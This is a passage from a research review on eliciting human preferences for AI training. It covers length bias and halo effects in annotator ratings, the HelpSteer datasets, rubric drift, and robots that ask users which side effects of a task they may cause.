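None of these analyses can show that length itself makes people like a response. Suppose one answer gives a single reason in 40 words and another gives two reasons in 70. If people value the second reason, the longer answer will get higher ratings even if nobody cares about the number of words. Someone who says they chose it because it was more informative would be right, and it would be a mistake to conclude that length had influenced them without their noticing.

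Chen and colleagues adjusted for which model wrote each response, so the result can't just mean that better models write more. Length also predicted ratings later in the conversations, when people compared two answers from the same model, although the effect was about a third as large. PRISM-X analyzed first responses separately because people may write more to a model they already like, which makes the whole conversation longer. Neither precaution separates the effect of extra words from the effect of extra content.

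An experiment could test whether people reward length itself. Researchers could make two longer versions of the same answer, one with padding and one with useful information, keep them equal in length, and show them to people at random. If the padded version also beat the original, length itself would explain part of the preference. Chen and colleagues propose a similar but broader experiment that would vary both the qualities and the concrete features of responses and ask people about each beforehand.

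Developers have to deal with length before they know whether it causes people's choices, because a model can learn a feature whether or not it does, as Movva and colleagues note. If people usually prefer longer answers because they contain more information, a reward model may still learn to score padding highly.

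## Rating each quality separately and writing down criteria

To keep a reward model from learning that padding is good, a developer can ask annotators to rate each quality of a response separately. People then judge the features and a formula combines them, which fits Dawes's findings. Annotators judge how accurate a response is without having to know how much accuracy matters to them.

### Marking faults and scoring qualities

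Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried an early version of this approach in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They asked annotators to identify three kinds of fault in an answer: passages that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent; passages that contained a false or unverifiable fact; and information missing from the answer as a whole. They trained a separate reward model to detect each kind, then trained a language model on a weighted sum of the three rewards.

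In one of their examples, someone asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence of the answer is false (it takes longer), and the second is true (water boils at a lower temperature there). Both are relevant, so each gets 0.3. The false sentence loses 0.5, the true one gains 0.5, and the answer gets another 0.3 for completeness, for a total of 0.9. An ordinary reward model would give the whole answer a single number, which wouldn't show which sentence to fix.

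Someone still has to decide how much each quality matters. Here the researchers chose the weights themselves after trying various combinations. When they lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the answers became 46 percent longer on average, more complete and more factual, but less relevant.

In a study by Wu and colleagues, two annotators agreed 83 percent of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, 92 percent on whether a sentence contained a false or unverifiable fact, and 85 percent on whether an answer was complete. These figures overstate how well they agreed, because some agreement happens by chance. About 75 percent of the answers were incomplete, so two people who guessed at that rate would agree on completeness 62.5 percent of the time. Annotators agreed much less on exactly where a fault began and ended. Even so, Wu and colleagues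 report that the annotators agreed more about each kind of fault than about which of two answers was better overall.

The benefit to the final model is less certain. In 200 comparisons with a model trained on overall preferences, annotators preferred the new model's answer 61 times and the other's 49 times, and called the rest ties. Chance could easily produce that difference. The new model's lead on completeness, 39 to 19, is less likely to be due to chance.

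Annotators can also score a whole response on several qualities. In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from Nvidia, about 200 people scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The follow-up, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), trained a reward model to predict all five scores for a response. Scoring verbosity separately should make the model less likely to rate a response as helpful just because it is long.

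HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators, and at least three rated each response. The table shows how well they agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Quality | At first | After clearer guidelines and quality checks | After a final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
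| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Some of the early disagreement was about what the questions meant. For example, the researchers had to clarify in the guidelines whether a response that contradicts an earlier part of the conversation is incoherent. Coherence scores were also nearly all high, and this measure of agreement is lower when scores vary little. But much of the improvement came from selecting which annotations to keep. For each response, the researchers kept the ratings of the three annotators who agreed most, and they and their contractor threw out about half of all annotations.

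The effort seems to have helped. A reward model trained on the first HelpSteer averaged 66.1 percent on a standard test of picking the better response, while the same model trained on HelpSteer2 averaged 88.8 percent. Annotators rated the same five qualities in both datasets, so splitting a judgement into five questions isn't enough by itself. The improvement must have come from more careful annotation, newer responses or both.

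Agreement also depends on the kind of fault. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), annotators agreed fairly well on whether a summary added facts that weren't in the original (0.56), but poorly on whether it distorted facts from the original (0.19). Distortions are probably harder to spot because the summary still contains the right names and numbers.

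By 2025 the HelpSteer series had returned to overall comparisons. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked more than 6,400 annotators which of two responses was better, by how much, and why in a sentence or two. Agreement was 0.89, but the researchers again kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. The figure therefore doesn't show that people find overall comparisons easier than separate scores.

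### When one quality affects the score for another

Separate scores are useful only if annotators can judge the qualities separately. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that when army officers rated their men on qualities such as physique, intelligence and leadership, each man's ratings were more alike than seemed plausible. He called this the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences judgements of their particular qualities. In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, the students who found a cold teacher's accent irritating showed the same effect.

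Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether annotators' overall impression of an AI response affects how they rate its individual qualities. They sometimes showed annotators a response that a model had written to a different request. These responses were irrelevant, but no more likely to contain false statements or contradict themselves. Annotators still marked them down for both, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Some may have misread the instructions, but a bad overall impression better explains why they reported more contradictions.

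In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed the models to write cautiously or assertively. Annotators checked the responses for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Annotators found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
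| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Annotators found errors about half as often as the researchers did in cautious responses, but only a tenth as often in assertive ones. A developer relying on the annotators would conclude that assertive writing makes a model more accurate. The researchers found errors at a higher rate in assertive responses (24.6 percent) than in cautious ones (12.5 percent), but the percentages imply that they checked only about 50 to 60 responses of each kind, so the difference could be chance. They also knew what the experiment was about, which could have biased their checks.

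Annotators may have relied on tone because they had little time. They were free to look facts up, but they were paid £0.60 for each pair of responses and earned a median of just over £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read both responses and check each for seven kinds of error. This failure differs from those in most of the earlier experiments, because an annotator may know exactly how much accuracy matters to them and still reward a confident falsehood that they believe.

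People's stated reasons are unlikely to reveal how much style influenced their choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used an AI model to classify the reasons annotators wrote for their choices. Only 5.9 percent mentioned style, which the researchers took as a sign that their guidelines had focused annotators on substance. That may be right, but an annotator who trusts a response because it sounds confident will say they chose it for its accuracy.

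HelpSteer's scores also overlap a great deal. In the first dataset, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0 percent of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explained 72.7 percent (a correlation of 0.8525, squared), so the other three added almost nothing. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose to 0.94. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness mattered more because nearly all the newer responses were coherent.

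A correlation of 0.94 is suspiciously high, though. If two annotators agree at 0.79, the average of three annotators' scores has a reliability of about 0.92. So if annotators' mistakes about helpfulness were unrelated to their mistakes about correctness, the two sets of scores should correlate at only about 0.92, even if the two qualities were the same thing. This rough calculation suggests that annotators who scored a response too high on one quality tended to do so on the other.

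This could be a halo effect, or a single missed error could be raising both scores. Someone who overlooks a false date will score the response too high on correctness and, reasonably, on helpfulness too. A developer could test for a halo effect by having different people score the two qualities. If the correlation fell by more than ordinary disagreement between annotators would explain, the original scores contained a halo. Using different people wouldn't remove the effect of an assertive tone, because they would all read the same response. To remove that effect, annotators need more time or a list of the factual claims without the surrounding prose.

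### Criteria that change during grading

Developers can also ask people to write their own list of scoring criteria, called a rubric. *ExecRubrics* (2026) describes the usual method, which adds up the points for the criteria a response meets and divides by the total positive points available. This assumes that meeting a criterion adds the same value whatever else the response does, the condition Smith and Dyer call difference independence. For instance, a rubric that gives points for citing sources gives the same number whether the response's conclusion is right or wrong.

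In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine people experienced in building AI products write criteria for judging a model's outputs on a simple task. The model had picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. The participants used a tool that suggested criteria, let them mark outputs as good or bad, and looked for automatic checks that matched their marks.

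Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of mistake they hadn't anticipated, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another wondered whether "no hashtags" meant that the model should leave out #Nike or could list it as Nike. Shankar and colleagues call these changes criteria drift.

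Nine volunteers are too few to show how common this is. If they were a random sample, five in nine would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 20 to 85 percent. Most participants were also working on the researchers' task, so they had no reason to have criteria in advance. People grading outputs from their own product might have firmer views, or they might change their minds more because they care more about getting it right.

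Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on final criteria with more time, because they were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. A new model that produces different kinds of outputs could lead them to revise the criteria again. The researchers compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes their students make.

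Criteria can also change without new examples. In *Practitioner Voices Summit* (2026), teachers wrote personal rubrics for judging AI tools, showed them to a partner, answered questions and then revised them. In *iRULER* (2026), AI help with writing rubrics improved their clarity and raised people's confidence in them more than two other methods did. But people can write a clear rubric and feel confident in it even if it doesn't match what they would choose. In the experiments with swapped photographs, some people confidently explained choices they hadn't made.

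### Whether rubrics predict choices

The largest test so far comes from OpenAI, which in 2025 asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It used some of their answers to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out the models' intended behaviour. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the exercise into a set of rubrics. Participants ranked four responses to a contested request, such as a question about universal basic income, then rated six suggested criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add and rate their own criteria.

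The researchers combined everyone's ratings into one rubric per request, with about 15 criteria on average. To test the rubrics, they had 982 people rank three responses to each of several requests. One was the original response that the group had ranked highest, and the other two were new versions of it written by a model. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, whether or not they had taken part in the original study. The scores matched the whole group's average ranking more often, in about 75 percent of pairs.

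That second figure may be inflated. The model wrote one of the two new versions by following the rubric, so the test partly measured whether people like responses written to fit it. On the four original responses, which weren't tailored to the criteria, the scores matched the group's ranking in only 61 percent of pairs. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two sets of responses differed too much for an easy comparison. But the test on the original responses should have been easier in at least one respect, because participants had read those responses before writing their criteria.

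A shorter version of each rubric, with at most four equally weighted criteria, predicted the rankings about as well as the full version. This result fits Dawes's finding that equal weights often work nearly as well as better ones. The result also suggests that people's exact ratings from −10 to 10 added little once the researchers knew which criteria were popular.

These results don't show whether a person's own rubric predicts that person's choices, because every score pools the answers of about 17 people. Hitzig and colleagues have most of the data they would need to test this. In the follow-up, 685 of the original participants ranked the new versions alongside the original response, for requests whose criteria they had already rated. If each person's own ratings predicted their new rankings better than the pooled ratings did, that would be good evidence that people know how their standards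 differ from other people's. If the pooled ratings did just as well, the rubrics would mainly record what people want in general, much like the shared ideal of a romantic partner.

Rubrics may work better when they describe something concrete. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) built criteria from discussions with communities that use objects such as Braille notetakers and the mridangam, a South Indian drum. Judgments made with these rubrics about whether an image was culturally appropriate matched the majority view of workshop participants for over 80 percent of the images. Participants also supplied details that an AI-written rubric had missed, such as the black circle on the drum's skin. But they mostly had to know what a drum looks like, which is easier than knowing how they would weigh balance against frankness in an answer about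 basic income. The 80 percent figure also measures agreement with the majority, so it doesn't show how well the rubrics matched any individual's view.

### Asking before or after the examples

When people change their criteria while grading, their first answer may have been invalid. In that case, the participants who wanted every entity to be a proper noun didn't really hold that standard, and an AI trained on it would have enforced a rule that nobody wanted. Or they may have learned what they wanted by looking at examples, so the first answer was a reasonable guess and the later one is better.

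The second reading is more convincing for the criteria people added. Someone who hasn't yet seen a kind of mistake can't be expected to forbid it, and Keeney's work shows that people leave out their own objectives even in decisions that matter to them. The move from "all" to "most" is harder to interpret. The participants may have realised that one stray entity does little harm, or they may have become used to a model that kept making the mistake.

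To separate these explanations, researchers could show one group outputs from a good model and another group outputs from a poor one, then ask both to write criteria and grade the same new outputs. If the people who had seen the poor outputs graded more leniently, they had adjusted their standards to the outputs they had seen. If the two groups wrote similar criteria, it would be more plausible that they had learned something about what they wanted by seeing examples.

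If people learn from examples, developers should show them examples before asking for criteria, and choose examples that cover as many kinds of success and failure as possible. Two of the nine participants in Shankar and colleagues' study graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and both found it very useful. Some of the others wished they had done the same, including one who thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

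If people adjust their criteria to whatever they have just seen, their later answers aren't necessarily better than their earlier ones. Developers would need to ask more than once, with different examples each time, and rely mainly on the criteria people keep giving. They would also have a reason to ask for some criteria before showing any examples. For example, a hospital that uses AI to summarise calls with patients should decide in advance that summaries must not identify the patients, so that nobody relaxes the rule after seeing a model break it repeatedly.

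Asking for criteria first can also affect the overall judgement. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores were more closely related to specific errors when annotators had just checked for those errors. They attribute this to priming, though part of the difference may arise because the same person gave both answers, while in the comparison the overall score and the list of errors came from different people. As with reasons, it is still safer to record the overall choice first, as Hitzig and colleagues did. The criteria may then justify the choice just made, so the fair test is whether they predict the person's choices between responses they haven't seen.

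Whichever order developers use, they need to let people change their earlier grades. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with previous grades. An AI trained on those grades would learn a standard that the participant had already abandoned.

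## AI agents that ask which features they may change

AI agents that clean houses or manage files change many things on the way to their goals, and users rarely have the time or foresight to list every change they would mind. Asking about every change would be tedious, so the agent has to choose its questions. An annotator can usually go back and correct a grade, but a user who permits a change by mistake may find out only after the agent has made it, for example by dirtying the carpet.

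*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a way to choose which features to ask about and illustrates it with a robot in a small building. The user tells the robot to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and would dirty it. The other routes go through a closed door, and the faster ones also involve moving a box that may hold something fragile. Only the user knows what is in the boxes.

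The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into free, locked and unknown. It may change free features, such as its own location, but not locked ones. It treats unknown features as locked until the user permits a change. It then looks for the highest-value plan that obeys these limits. A plan's value is V = Σ x(s,a) r(s,a), where r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and x(s,a) is the expected number of times the plan takes that action in that state. To be safe, a plan must have x(s,a) = 0 for every action in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from how the robot found it.

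### Finding the features worth asking about

Many unknown features make no difference to the robot's plans. Zhang and colleagues call a feature relevant if the best plan would change it under at least one combination of permissions. To find the relevant features, the robot first plans as if it may change everything. The best plan then crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. Next it plans as if the carpet were off limits, and the best route moves box b1 and opens door d2. If b1 is also off limits, the best route moves box b2 instead. If b2 is off limits too, the robot has to walk around the boxes before opening d2. No combination of permissions leads it to move the third box or open the third door, so it never asks about them.

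Each of the four relevant features can be locked or free, which gives 16 combinations, but the robot has to plan for only five. For example, the best plan with the carpet locked doesn't move b2, so locking b2 as well can't change that plan. In the worst case, though, the number it has to plan for still doubles with each relevant feature.

### Choosing the question with the smallest maximum regret

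Suppose the robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about k features. Let q be the features it asks about and c the unknown features that the user would really allow it to change. After the answer, the robot may change only unknown features that are in both sets. The value of its best remaining plan is

u(q, c) = the highest V of any plan that changes no unknown feature outside q ∩ c.

The regret of asking about q is how much better the robot would have done by asking about a different set, q′. The robot doesn't know c, so it considers the worst case:

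MR(q) = the maximum, over all q′ and c, of u(q′, c) − u(q, c).

It then asks the question with the smallest MR(q), which is called the minimax-regret question.

For a small example, let the carpet route be worth 10 and the route through door d2 worth 5, and add a long route with no side effects worth 2. The robot may ask about one feature. (We can ignore the routes that move a box, since they need two permissions.)

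| What the user would allow | Value after asking about the carpet | Value after asking about the door | Regret of asking about the carpet | Regret of asking about the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Carpet only | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Door only | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Asking about the carpet leaves a maximum regret of 3, and asking about the door leaves 8, so the robot asks about the carpet.

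Choosing the option with the best worst outcome, a more familiar kind of caution, wouldn't help here because either question may get a refusal, which leaves the robot with 2. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer minimax regret partly because it penalises a choice only if another would have done better given the same preferences. Minimax regret also guarantees a limit on the loss without an estimate of how likely each preference is.

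However, ignoring likelihood can lead the robot to ask a question with a lower average value. Suppose the robot has data showing that users allow dirty carpets 10 percent of the time and open doors 90 percent of the time. Asking about the carpet gives an average value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while asking about the door gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7. The minimax-regret robot would still ask about the carpet. The rule therefore makes most sense when the robot has little information about its user.

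When the robot can ask about several features, the ones in its lowest-penalty plan aren't always the best to ask about. In an example based on Zhang and colleagues' slides, a route over carpets 1 and 2 has a penalty of 0, a route over carpet 1 alone has a penalty of 1, a route over carpet 3 has a penalty of 10, and a route that avoids all carpets has a penalty of 20. If the robot asks about carpets 1 and 2, the user may refuse carpet 1 when they would have allowed carpet 3. The robot then has to avoid all carpets, and its penalty is 10 higher than it needed to be (a regret of 10). If it asks about carpets 1 and 3, its regret is at most 1, which happens when the user allows carpet 1 and would also have allowed carpet 2.

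Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 simulated layouts, each with ten carpets on a six-by-six grid. The method found the minimax-regret question much faster than an exhaustive search. Its advantage over a simpler method, which adds features one plan at a time, was greatest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. The tests also simulated the user, so the results measure how well the robot chooses its questions but not how well people answer them.

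### When every route changes something

The 2018 method starts with a plan that the robot already knows is safe and improves it. The original building has no such plan, because every route to the switch dirties the carpet or opens a door. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) handles this case by having the robot ask about one feature at a time. The robot stops once it finds a plan whose changes are all permitted or proves that no safe plan exists. In the second case, it tells the user that it can't do the task safely. The robot tries to ask as few questions as possible on average, so it now needs an estimate of how likely the user is to permit each change.

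Suppose a robot can take two routes. Both cross a carpet, and each then goes through a different door. The user allows the carpet with probability 0.5 and each door with probability 0.6. Asking about the carpet first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes and the robot can stop asking. The average rises to 2.24 if the robot starts with a door, which the user is more likely to allow, and keeps pursuing the most promising route.

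One of the researchers' rules gives this answer by crediting progress towards either result. The robot has a safe plan once it has permission for the carpet and at least one door, so a yes about the carpet meets one of two conditions, while a no blocks both routes. The carpet therefore scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Each door scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5.

A slower rule also estimates how many questions remain after each answer. It does better if, say, the user allows the carpet with probability 0.9 but each door with only 0.1. The robot should then start with the doors, because the user will probably refuse both, which would show that the task is impossible. This takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 if the robot starts with the carpet. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules came close to the smallest possible average number of questions.

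### Learning about side effects from feedback

A robot can ask whether it may dirty a rug only if its model includes the possibility that someone would mind. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) considers robots whose models initially leave this possibility out. In one simulation, a robot pushes a box across a room, and its model starts with no penalty for pushing the box over the rug. The robot learns this penalty from feedback, then applies it in places where it has received no feedback.

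The researchers compared several kinds of simulated human feedback. The robot needed relatively few examples to learn from corrections, in which the person stops it and shows it a better action. Demonstrations of the whole task worked less well, partly because they gave no information about places the demonstrator never went. Approval of randomly chosen actions also reduced the damage, but a strict approver who rejected every side effect gave the robot no way to distinguish mild damage from severe damage.

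This approach also allows for trade-offs. The robot may do its main task worse to avoid side effects, but only up to a limit. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that someone may prefer a little dirt on the rug to a robot that takes ten times as long. In the 2018 method, a locked feature stays locked however much the robot could gain by changing it.

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the robot choose both which situations to ask about and what form of feedback to request. It may ask for an approval, a correction or a ranking of two actions, or track where the person is looking. The choice depends on how much the robot expects to learn, how much effort the request takes and how likely the person is to respond. They assume that any feedback the robot gets is immediate and accurate, and they too tested the method only in simulation.

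### What a list of permissions can miss

Even careful, honest answers can mislead the 2018 robot, because it treats each feature as simply free or locked. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user allows interior doors to stay open only as long as the exterior doors stay closed. Suppose the robot asks about an interior door and the user says yes, assuming that the front door will be shut. It then asks about the front door, and the user says yes again, assuming that the interior doors will be shut. The robot leaves both open and the cat gets out. Neither question had a definite answer, because the doors weren't preferentially independent, meaning that the user's preference about each one depended on whether the other was open.

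The robot could ask about combinations of doors instead, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of doors. It can keep the cat in with fewer questions by treating every door as one it may open but must close again before it finishes. This may waste a little time when the user wouldn't have minded a door being left open.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that permission to change one feature gives no information about permission to change another. This different kind of independence often fails harmlessly. Someone who lets the robot dirty the hall carpet will probably let it dirty the identical carpet upstairs, so a robot that ignores the connection just asks unnecessary questions. A robot that knows the same answer applies to every box can ask about only one.

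A feature missing from the robot's model is more dangerous. The 2018 robot is assumed to have a complete model of how its actions affect the world, and the 2020 version adds the assumption that the user understands the features in that model. If the model includes doors but not the cat, the robot can ask about the door but not whether the cat may go outside, so the user has to think of the cat.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested a robot whose model left out a feature that mattered, the type of floor surface. Without it, the robot was worse at learning to avoid the rug. It couldn't tell a rug from a bare floor, so the person seemed to approve and disapprove of the same action. More answers can't fix this unless the robot also gets a way to represent the difference.

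### The cost of a wrong answer

The regret calculation covers every set of changes the user might allow, but it assumes the user answers correctly. If a share e of the permissions a robot receives are mistaken, and the mistakes are independent, a plan that relies on n permissions has a 1 − (1 − e)^n chance of making at least one unwanted change. If e is 5 percent, that chance is 23 percent for a plan that relies on five permissions and 40 percent for one that relies on ten.

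Mistakes may not be independent, since a distracted user may get several answers wrong at once. If mistakes always occurred together, the chance of at least one unwanted change would stay at 5 percent, but the robot would make all the unwanted changes at once. If they never occurred together, the chance would be 25 percent for five permissions and 50 percent for ten. For a given number of permissions, the average number of unwanted changes is the same in both cases.

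A robot could reduce the risk by preferring plans that rely on fewer permissions. Suppose one plan is worth 10 points and needs five permissions, while another is worth 9 points and needs one. If each permission has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the first plan leads to 0.25 unwanted changes on average and the second to 0.05. The second plan is better if each unwanted change does more than 5 points of harm. The 2018 robot would choose the first because it treats every permission as correct.

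The share of approvals that are mistaken also depends on how often the agent proposes forbidden actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers approved or refused actions proposed by an AI agent, half of which broke a rule. The 40 volunteers who could see the rules and the full history of the task still approved 28 percent of the forbidden actions and refused 13 percent of the legitimate ones, so about a quarter of their approvals were mistaken. If only one proposed action in ten had been forbidden, about 3.5 percent of approvals would have been mistaken at the same error rates.

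These volunteers were enforcing rules the researchers gave them, and they could spot some violations only by connecting several earlier steps. People answering a simple question about their own carpet should do better, but the study is a reason not to assume they will make no mistakes.

A mistaken refusal usually does less harm. If the user in the worked example wrongly refuses the carpet, the robot takes the long route and gets 2 instead of 10, but it changes nothing that the user wanted to keep. When the robot has no safe plan, one mistaken refusal may make it give up on a task it could have done. That would be annoying if the task was to flip a light switch, and much worse if it was to turn off a heater that someone had left on. Still, when the robot reports that it can't finish, the user has a chance to reconsider, which they wouldn't have if it had broken an ornament.

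### Are permission questions easier than importance questions?

People can answer a permission question with a yes or no, without saying how much a feature matters, as an importance question requires. Regan and Boutilier similarly propose asking people whether an outcome is worth at least a certain amount. They argue that this demands less of people than naming the value, but as a reason for their design, not as an experimental result.

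The worked example gives some support to the idea that giving permission is easier than stating a weight. The carpet route is worth 8 points more than the route with no side effects. If those are the only two options, the user should give permission if they would mind a dirty carpet by less than 8 points. Someone who would mind by 2 points but misjudges this as 5 still gives the right answer, although their stated weight would be badly wrong. Only people whose true weight is close to 8 need to know it precisely.

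However, this works only if the user knows what the robot stands to gain. Asked "May I dirty the carpet?", a user who counts a dirty carpet as a 3-point loss may well refuse, and the robot then loses 8 points to save them 3. If the robot adds that the carpet route would save five minutes, the user has to weigh five minutes against a dirty carpet, which is a trade-off question with a yes-or-no answer. The user also has to picture what the action will lead to. Saisubramanian and colleagues suspect that people may find it hard to approve actions in isolation, because a single action doesn't show how the robot will behave overall.

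Some evidence suggests that people's answers about what an AI agent may do depend on the details of the action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people whether an AI assistant should take various actions automatically, only after asking, or never. The 35 participants who later wrote standing rules each judged two examples in each of four categories, such as spending money and deleting things. They gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of 140 cases.

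In three of the four categories, people could reasonably allow one example and not the other, because one was part of a task the user had requested and the other was the assistant's own idea. For example, a user might let the assistant pay a necessary fee but not buy an optional extra, though both are spending. The result suggests that "May I spend your money?" is too broad for many people to give a single answer.

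During a simulated day, these participants also had to decide on 56 actions of a kind to which they had earlier answered "never", and they approved 24. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, since the later actions weren't identical to the earlier examples and no real money or messages were at stake. Yan can't tell which approvals were mistakes. The count also leaves out anyone who turned their "never" into a standing rule, because the assistant then blocked the action without asking.

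*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines permission to share personal data. All but 3 percent of participants shared some data that the task didn't need. When participants wrongly believed that the task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78 percent of the time. The study judged these choices by whether the task needed the data, not by whether the person minded sharing it. Someone may not mind sharing an unneeded workspace name, or may deliberately withhold a child's name even if the task can't go ahead without it.

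Wu and colleagues also found that broad permissions suit some subjects better than others. About 85 percent of participants either allowed all the data requests they saw about entertainment or refused them all, and the figure was similar for smart-home devices. For shopping, finance and travel, it was only 32 to 44 percent. An agent could reasonably ask one general question about film preferences, but it should ask separately about a user's bank balance and tax status.

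Neither Yan nor Wu and colleagues compared permission questions with importance questions, so their results don't show which kind people answer more accurately. Researchers could ask the same people both kinds of question about the same changes, then have an agent make some of those changes in their homes or files and record which ones they minded. The agent would have to make some changes that people had refused as well as some they had allowed, because otherwise researchers couldn't detect mistaken refusals. They could start with harmless, reversible changes, such as moving a chair or renaming a folder.

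## Learning systems that ask which feature mattered

A robot that asks permission needs only a yes or no about each change, but one that has to trade off features, such as speed against distance from other cars, needs to know how much weight a person gives each feature. Some systems also ask people which feature decided each choice, to learn these weights faster than from comparisons alone.

### Naming the decisive feature

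Basu and colleagues tried this with driving. A person watches a simulated car take two paths through the same traffic, picks the better one, and then says which of seven features was most responsible for the preference. The features include speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane.

To learn from the answer, the program needs a model of how people answer. Basu and colleagues assume that the chance of naming a feature rises with its weight times the difference between the options on that feature:

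P(naming f) = exp(β w_f d_f) / Σ exp(β w_i d_i),

where w_f is the feature's weight, d_f is the size of the difference, and β is how reliably the person names the feature that contributes most. The sum runs over all the features, each scored so that more is better. People will therefore rarely name a feature with a large weight if the two options hardly differ on it.

Suppose the flat-hunter picks flat B, which has a shorter commute and more space, over the cheaper flat A. The program starts with two possible sets of weights and assigns them equal probability. The flats' scores differ by 4 points on rent, 4 on commute and 3 on size, and β is 1.

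| | Commute matters more (rent 0.3, commute 0.5, size 0.2) | Size matters more (rent 0.3, commute 0.2, size 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent's contribution | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Commute's contribution | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Size's contribution | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Chance of picking B | 80% | 75% |
| Chance of naming the commute | 59% | 22% |

After each answer, the program multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance of that answer under those weights, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Picking B raises the probability that commute matters more only slightly, from 50 to 52 percent, because both sets of weights predict that choice. Naming the commute then raises it to 74 percent.

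The formula ignores which option a feature favours. Someone who picked B presumably wouldn't say that rent decided it, since rent favoured A, but the formula gives that answer a probability of at least 26 percent. Basu and colleagues chose this design so that a person who picks the wrong option by mistake can still tell the program which feature matters. They mention an alternative, which is to make it improbable that people name a feature that favours the option they rejected.

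People can also answer "I don't know", in which case the program learns only from the comparison. In simulations with one set of true weights, after 40 queries, the program gave a probability of 0.8 to weights close to the true ones if users had this option, compared with 0.6 if they had to name a feature every time. But this probability fell to 0.23 if the program also tried to predict when users would answer "I don't know". Basu and colleagues had expected a better model of the user to help, and suspect that it interfered with how the program picks its queries.

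Other simulations used 20 sets of true weights. Adding feature queries brought the program closer to the true weights in the same number of rounds, both when the simulated users answered perfectly and when they made realistic errors. As answers about features became more random than the program assumed, its performance fell only to about the level it reached with comparisons alone.

That is reassuring about random errors, but the experiments on introspection suggest that people's errors can be systematic. Suppose the flat-hunter cares most about size but always says "commute" because it sounds more sensible. Each such answer multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong weights by 2.7. If all the pairs are like this one, five such answers push those odds above 100 to 1, and the flat-hunter's choices between flats do little to correct them.

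### How well people answered

Basu and colleagues ran a pilot with a few people to estimate how reliable real answers are. β, which measures the reliability of the comparisons, averaged 1.6 when people only compared paths and 5.65 when they also named features. If one path is worth half a point more than another, a person with a β of 1.6 picks it 69 percent of the time, and a person with a β of 5.65 picks it 94 percent.

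Part of this improvement probably comes from how the program chose the pairs. To make the answers about features more useful, it chose paths that differed in only a few features, and such paths are easier to compare. The participants thought that naming features had improved their comparisons. Naming features may also have led them to choose by a simple rule, which would make their choices more consistent without bringing them closer to what they wanted. Showing people the same pairs with and without the question about features would separate these explanations.

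The pilot estimate of β for answers about features was 3.8. If only two features matter and their contributions differ by half a point, someone with that β names the feature that contributes more 87 percent of the time. That would be good self-insight, but the estimate comes from very few people, and Basu and colleagues don't explain how they determined the true weights they checked the answers against.

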